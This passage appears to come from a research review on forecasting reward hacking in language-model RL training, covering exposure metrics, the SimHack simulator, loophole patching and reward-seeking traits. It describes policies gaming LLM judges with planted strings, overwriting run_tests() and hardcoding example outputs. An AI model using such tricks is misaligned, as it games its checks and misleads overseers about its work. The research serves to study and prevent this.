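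| First exploited pattern (exposure) | Other planted pattern (exposure) | Forecast onset and window | Actual onset | Onset of the other pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm claim (3.33) | Theorem claim (1.35) | 82 (44–153) | 60 | – |
| Algorithm claim (3.37) | Theorem claim (0.89) | 81 (43–151) | 50 | 70 |
| "{" (4.33) | "Thought process:" (1.46) | 62 (33–117) | 40 | 50 |
| "{" (4.55) | "Thought process:" (1.24) | 59 (32–111) | 40 | 170 |
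| Theorem claim (3.23) | Fake system notice (1.43) | 84 (45–158) | 60 | – |
| Theorem claim (3.66) | Fake system notice (1.55) | 74 (40–139) | 50 | – |

Exposure correctly predicted which pattern would appear first in all six runs. False-positive rate alone would have been wrong in the first four, and propensity alone in the last two. Every onset fell within its forecast window but earlier than the central forecast, so the formula predicted onset somewhat too late when fewer patterns were competing.

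Lyu and colleagues tested fairly clear cases. They trained a policy only if the leading pattern's exposure was at least 1.3 times the runner-up's, and in practice it was always more than twice as high. They abandoned another pair of patterns because sampling error could easily have reversed the disagreement they wanted to test.

### Patching one loophole

A developer who finds a loophole can block it with a rule. To test what happens next, Lyu and colleagues repeated four of the main runs with one pattern blocked, again recording forecasts before training. They chose runs in which exposure and false-positive rate would give different forecasts for the remaining patterns. The forecasts based on exposure were right in three of the four runs, and those based on false-positive rate were right in none.

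In two of these runs they blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, and the policy exploited the same pattern as before. In the other two they blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited first, and it exploited a different one only 10 or 20 steps later than in the original run. Patching the most dangerous loophole delayed exploitation only briefly because the policy soon exploited another, as Zarov and colleagues also found with their agents.

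The one wrong forecast points to a weakness in exposure as a measure. The forecast was the fake system notice, which the judge accepted on 30% of problems. But the judge already accepted 26% of the starting policy's answers overall, so writing the notice was barely better than giving an ordinary answer, and training hardly reinforced it.

### Why policies hacked only on hard problems

Lyu and colleagues classed a problem as hard if the original policy had solved it once or twice in eight attempts, and as easy if it had solved it five to seven times. Twelve pairs of core runs differed only in difficulty. In seven of those pairs, policies exploited a pattern on hard problems but not on easy ones, and the reverse never happened. On easy problems, even patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 did not spread.

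Group-based training explains most of this. If the judge accepts a share q of the answers in a group, the average advantage of a pattern with false-positive rate F is approximately

(F − q) / √(q(1 − q))

Suppose F is 0.6. On hard problems, where the judge accepts about 20% of all answers, the pattern's average advantage is (0.6 − 0.2)/0.4 = 1. On easy problems, where it accepts about 65%, the average advantage is about −0.1. The judge is equally easy to fool in both cases, but on easy problems an honest answer usually scores better, so training suppresses the pattern.

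Some developers skip the division by the standard deviation. Lyu and colleagues calculate that an accepted answer would still have about twice the advantage on hard problems, because its reward would be further above the group's average.

Multiplying this average advantage by propensity gives a better predictor than exposure. Its AUROC in the core runs was 0.993, mainly because it gives low scores to patterns with high exposure on easy problems. Lyu and colleagues treat it as a secondary analysis, and it didn't correct the wrong forecast in the blocked runs. The hard and easy problems also came from different mixtures of sources, so difficulty may not account for the whole difference.

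### Later takeovers

A policy doesn't always end up with the pattern it exploits first. In three of the six two-pattern runs, the other planted pattern had replaced the first by step 300. Before training, the later pattern's exposure was between 0.89 and 1.46, lower than that of any pattern that had come first.

The same formula for average advantage explains why. When hacking begins, the judge accepts about a fifth of all answers. It accepts both patterns more often than that, so both have an advantage, and the more common one spreads faster. Once most answers in each group use "{", the average acceptance rate approaches 69%, the rate at which the judge accepts "{", so that pattern has almost no advantage left. "Thought process:" still has one because the judge accepts it 86% of the time, and it spreads if the policy hasn't stopped writing it. In all six runs where a second pattern spread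 (two main runs, one blocked run and these three), the second pattern had a higher false-positive rate than the first.

So the false-positive rate is a poor predictor of which loophole comes first, but it may better predict which one the policy uses at the end of a long run. For the second pattern to overtake the first, the policy must still be writing it when the first one peaks. In the run with the forecast for step 82, the theorem claim had a higher false-positive rate but had disappeared from the policy's answers, and the algorithm claim remained more common.

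### How far planted patterns generalise

All of this evidence comes from one small policy, integer-answer mathematics and patterns that Lyu and colleagues planted. The three control policies, which had no planted patterns, showed no hacking in 300 steps. Hacking was more frequent at higher doses, occurring in none of 112 cases at 0.3%, 2 at 1.2% and 7 at 4.0%. With so few cases, the trend was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.056).

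A longer run might produce hacking without planting. If one pattern accounted for the whole natural exposure of 0.03, the onset formula would predict hacking only after more than 10,000 steps. That is far outside the range of the data, and a pattern that rare could just as easily vanish.

Natural patterns may also be harder to audit. For nearly every pattern, Lyu and colleagues knew exactly which string the policy would write, and tested that string. Small changes in wording can matter a lot, since a string's false-positive rate differed from its pattern's average by as much as 67 percentage points. Replacing each string's rate with its pattern's average lowered the AUROC from 0.974 to 0.960. Estimating propensity from the average probability per token, instead of counting how often the policy wrote the pattern, lowered it to 0.543, because that average is higher for short, repetitive strings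 whether or not the policy often writes them.

Newer judges can still have these flaws. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a 2026 model, accepted "{" on 84.7% of problems and almost nothing else. Qwen3.8-27B, also from 2026, accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5%, "True" on 0.4% and none of the other strings. Even with planted patterns, its highest exposure would have been below 0.17, so Lyu and colleagues didn't train against it. An audit like theirs could confirm that a judge rejects every known pattern, but it wouldn't test patterns that aren't on the list.

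### Simulating a training recipe

Exposure compares patterns under one fixed set of training conditions. Deng and colleagues ask what happens when those conditions change. They define a training recipe as the starting policy, the problems and their order, and settings such as the learning rate and the number of answers per problem. They define the onset as the first step at which at least half of the policy's answers are hacks, a much higher threshold than Lyu and colleagues use.

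According to Deng and colleagues, a May 2026 post by Jessica Li on the blog of the AI company Prime Intellect found that the starting rate, or how often a policy hacks before training, was informative about the onset, but that training dynamics also mattered. In Deng and colleagues' own runs, some policies with a higher starting rate took considerably longer to reach the onset. Runs from the same starting policy also diverged when they changed the learning rate, the order of the problems or the number of answers, and even repeated runs of one recipe had different onsets. They therefore forecast a range of onsets for each recipe.

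Their simulator, SimHack, ignores the policy's billions of parameters. For each coding problem it tracks only the probabilities that the policy's next answer will be correct, a hack or something else. It stores the first two as log-odds relative to "something else". If z is the log-odds before training and Δ is the change that training has made so far, then

P(hack) = exp(z_hack + Δ_hack) / (1 + exp(z_correct + Δ_correct) + exp(z_hack + Δ_hack))

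Suppose a policy starts with 20% correct answers and 1% hacks on some problem, and training affects only the hacks. Hacks make up 17% of answers when their Δ reaches 3, and 60% when it reaches 5. A steady increase in Δ can therefore leave hacks rare for a long time and then quickly make them the majority of answers.

In each simulated step, SimHack picks the problems that the recipe schedules, draws random answers to them from the current probabilities, and calculates each answer's advantage within its group. Leaving out a term that smooths the updates, it then changes Δ for every problem according to

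new Δ = Δ + η·(A·Δ + b)

where η scales with the learning rate. A amplifies or weakens changes that have already happened on a problem. The term b adds a change that doesn't depend on them, so successful hacks on some problems can start hacking on another where the policy has hardly changed.

A and b depend on the answers in the batch and on how strongly each problem influences the others. SimHack learns two short lists of numbers for each behaviour on each problem, one for how it affects others and one for how others affect it, and combines them to estimate each effect. Learning a separate number for every pair of problems would take far too much data.

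To fit these numbers, Deng and colleagues trained a 0.6-billion-parameter policy ten times under one recipe. At every step, they compared SimHack's predicted probabilities with the proportions of correct answers, hacks and other answers that the policy produced, and adjusted the numbers to make the observed proportions as likely as possible. To forecast a new recipe, they measured the new starting policy's behaviour on each problem and simulated the recipe 100 times.

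### How accurate the simulator was

The main test used eight recipes for training a 4-billion-parameter policy, with ten real training runs per recipe. The loophole allowed the policy to write its own run_tests() function. The reference runs had used the smaller policy and only one of the recipes, so SimHack had to generalize to a larger model and, in most cases, to different settings.

SimHack's forecasts of the median onset were off by 11.3% on average. The rank correlation between forecast and actual onsets across the eight recipes was 0.85. Deng and colleagues also made forecasts from five real runs of each recipe and checked them against the other five. Those forecasts had an average error of 23.5% and a rank correlation of 0.67. A median of five runs is noisy, whereas SimHack can average over as many simulated runs as necessary.

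One of the eight recipes, the one with the lowest learning rate, makes the average error look a little smaller because both methods had an error of exactly zero on it. Deng and colleagues set the onset to the last step whenever a run doesn't reach the threshold, so probably neither the real nor the simulated runs reached it. Without that recipe, SimHack's average error is 12.9%, and its errors range from 7.9% (problems ordered with the most hackable first) to 19.3% (32 answers per problem).

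A developer deciding when to stop training may care more about unusually early onsets than typical ones. SimHack was only slightly better than five real runs at forecasting the step by which a fifth of runs would have reached the onset. Its average loss was 0.079, against 0.083 for the real runs, on a measure that penalises forecasts more for being too late than too early. With 32 answers per problem, SimHack was much worse than the real runs (0.144 against 0.038).

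The ten reference runs took about 133 GPU hours, compared with about 49 for a single run of the larger policy. Five real runs of each of the eight recipes would take about 1,960. This comparison leaves out the sampling used to measure the starting behaviour. Deng and colleagues sampled 1,024 answers to each of 992 problems, about as many answers as 20 average runs of the larger policy would produce at the default batch size. This sampling needs no training updates, and the same answers can be reused for every recipe with the same starting policy, so SimHack saves the most compute when a developer compares many recipes.

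### Choosing a safer order of problems

Deng and colleagues used the simulator to choose among different orders of the same problems. They designed several orders by hand, then trained policies on the four that looked best in simulation and on four simpler orders: random, easiest first, most hackable first and most hackable last. The selected orders delayed the onset of hacking by 96.6% on average compared with the simpler ones. Before the onset, the policies' rate of correct, honest answers was also 4.7% higher in relative terms.

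This result is useful, but it doesn't show how much the simulator contributed. Deng and colleagues had designed all the candidates to delay hacking, and they didn't train on the ones that the simulator rejected, so perhaps any of their designs would have done well. The rank correlation of 0.79 between simulated and actual onsets across the eight orders is better evidence for the simulator. Hacking still occurs eventually in these runs, but after more training.

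Training on the easiest problems first, a common practice, led to earlier hacking than many other orders did. Deng and colleagues suggest this is because the difficult problems come last, when few correct answers are left to compete with hacks. This explanation fits the finding that policies exploited LLM judges only on hard problems.

The simulator can also rank individual problems by how strongly a hack on one encourages hacks on others. Deng and colleagues tried this with a second loophole, which rewards code that passes only the examples shown in the prompt. The highest-ranked problem had an answer that returned stored values for three inputs and 0 for everything else. Such blatant cheating was at first much rarer than ordinary wrong code that happened to pass the examples, but it eventually took over, so the frequency of each kind of failure did not predict which one would dominate.

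### Fitting the two forecasts together

Lyu and colleagues found a strong rank correlation (−0.84) between exposure and onset, while Deng and colleagues found that the starting rate of hacking doesn't determine the onset. These findings are compatible because they answer different questions. Lyu and colleagues kept the learning rate, the number of answers and the length of training the same in every run, so they could compare loopholes well but couldn't measure how changing those settings would affect the onset.

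A successful hack in SimHack's main environment always earns the full reward, so the environment's false-positive rate is 1 and exposure depends only on how many successful hacks the policy produces per step. Quadrupling the number of answers per problem quadruples exposure, and Deng and colleagues found that more answers led to earlier hacking. But changing the learning rate changes how far each successful hack moves the policy while leaving exposure the same, and reordering the problems changes when the policy is trained on the ones it is likely to hack. Exposure at the start of training doesn't capture either effect, so forecasting across training recipes also requires a model of training.

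Both methods also need a list of hacks and a way to detect them. Lyu and colleagues wrote rules to recognise their 14 patterns. Deng and colleagues built both loopholes themselves and used a hidden test suite to label the answers. SimHack also needs reference runs on the same problems in which hacking has already happened. It could help a developer who has seen a small model hack an environment and wants to know how soon a larger one will, but it can't predict hacks that use a loophole no model exploited in the reference runs. Audits of coding environments could add some of the missing hacks to the list, though many flaws in those environments were discovered only during training.

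### Traits that spread without a target

A developer might also want to forecast general tendencies, such as trying to please whoever does the grading, that could lead to hacks on nobody's list. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give a formula for how such a trait changes in one training step. Let s be the amount of the trait in an answer, and let ω be the answer's probability after the step divided by its probability before. The average value of ω is 1, so

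change in average trait = E[ωs] − E[s] = Cov(ω, s)

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when training tends to favour answers that have the trait. The formula is a version of the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Suppose 40% of a policy's answers agree with a hint from the user, and a training step makes those answers 10% more probable on average. The share rises by 4 percentage points to 44%. If no answer has the trait, the covariance is zero and the trait can't spread, just as a pattern with zero propensity has zero exposure.

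This is an accounting identity, not a forecast, because nobody knows ω until the step is over. But the experiment that Soubki and colleagues used to check it bears on whether examining the reward is enough to predict reward hacking. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter policy on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded it only for correct answers. The prompts included hints, which were correct between 10% and 90% of the time depending on the run. When at least half the hints were correct, the trained policy followed almost every wrong hint in a separate test. The difference between runs came from the accuracy of the training hints. Inspecting the reward could not have revealed which policies would learn to follow wrong hints, because the reward was the same in every run and scored every answer correctly.

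*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a related framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which aims to measure the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as working out what the grader will reward.

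Simple counting shows why this is plausible. If a policy spends 1,000 training steps in one environment, a trick that works only there could be reinforced at every step. If those steps are split evenly across 100 environments, each local trick has only 10 steps in which to spread, while a strategy that works everywhere still has 1,000. *Physics of RL*, an earlier post, reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model in which reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it starts out very rare, provided training is varied enough. The rarer it is at first, the more variety it needs, and the boundary is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot.

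If this is right, it is a problem for forecasts based on exposure, because they treat each hack as a separate habit with its own starting rate. A policy that had learned to look for whatever the grader accepts could find a loophole it almost never exploited before training, and an audit of the starting policy would have given that loophole an exposure close to zero.

Evidence on whether training produces such policies is mixed. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI took four checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, a run without safety training. They taught each checkpoint that its grader favored one behavior and that its users or developers wanted another. Later checkpoints followed the grader more. This was a production run, but only one, and it doesn't isolate the effect of environment variety.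 vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the same shift toward the grader. The two models were trained differently, so both results could be correct. A direct test of the prediction would train the same starting policy on different numbers of environments, with the same total compute, and measure how much each resulting policy follows its grader.
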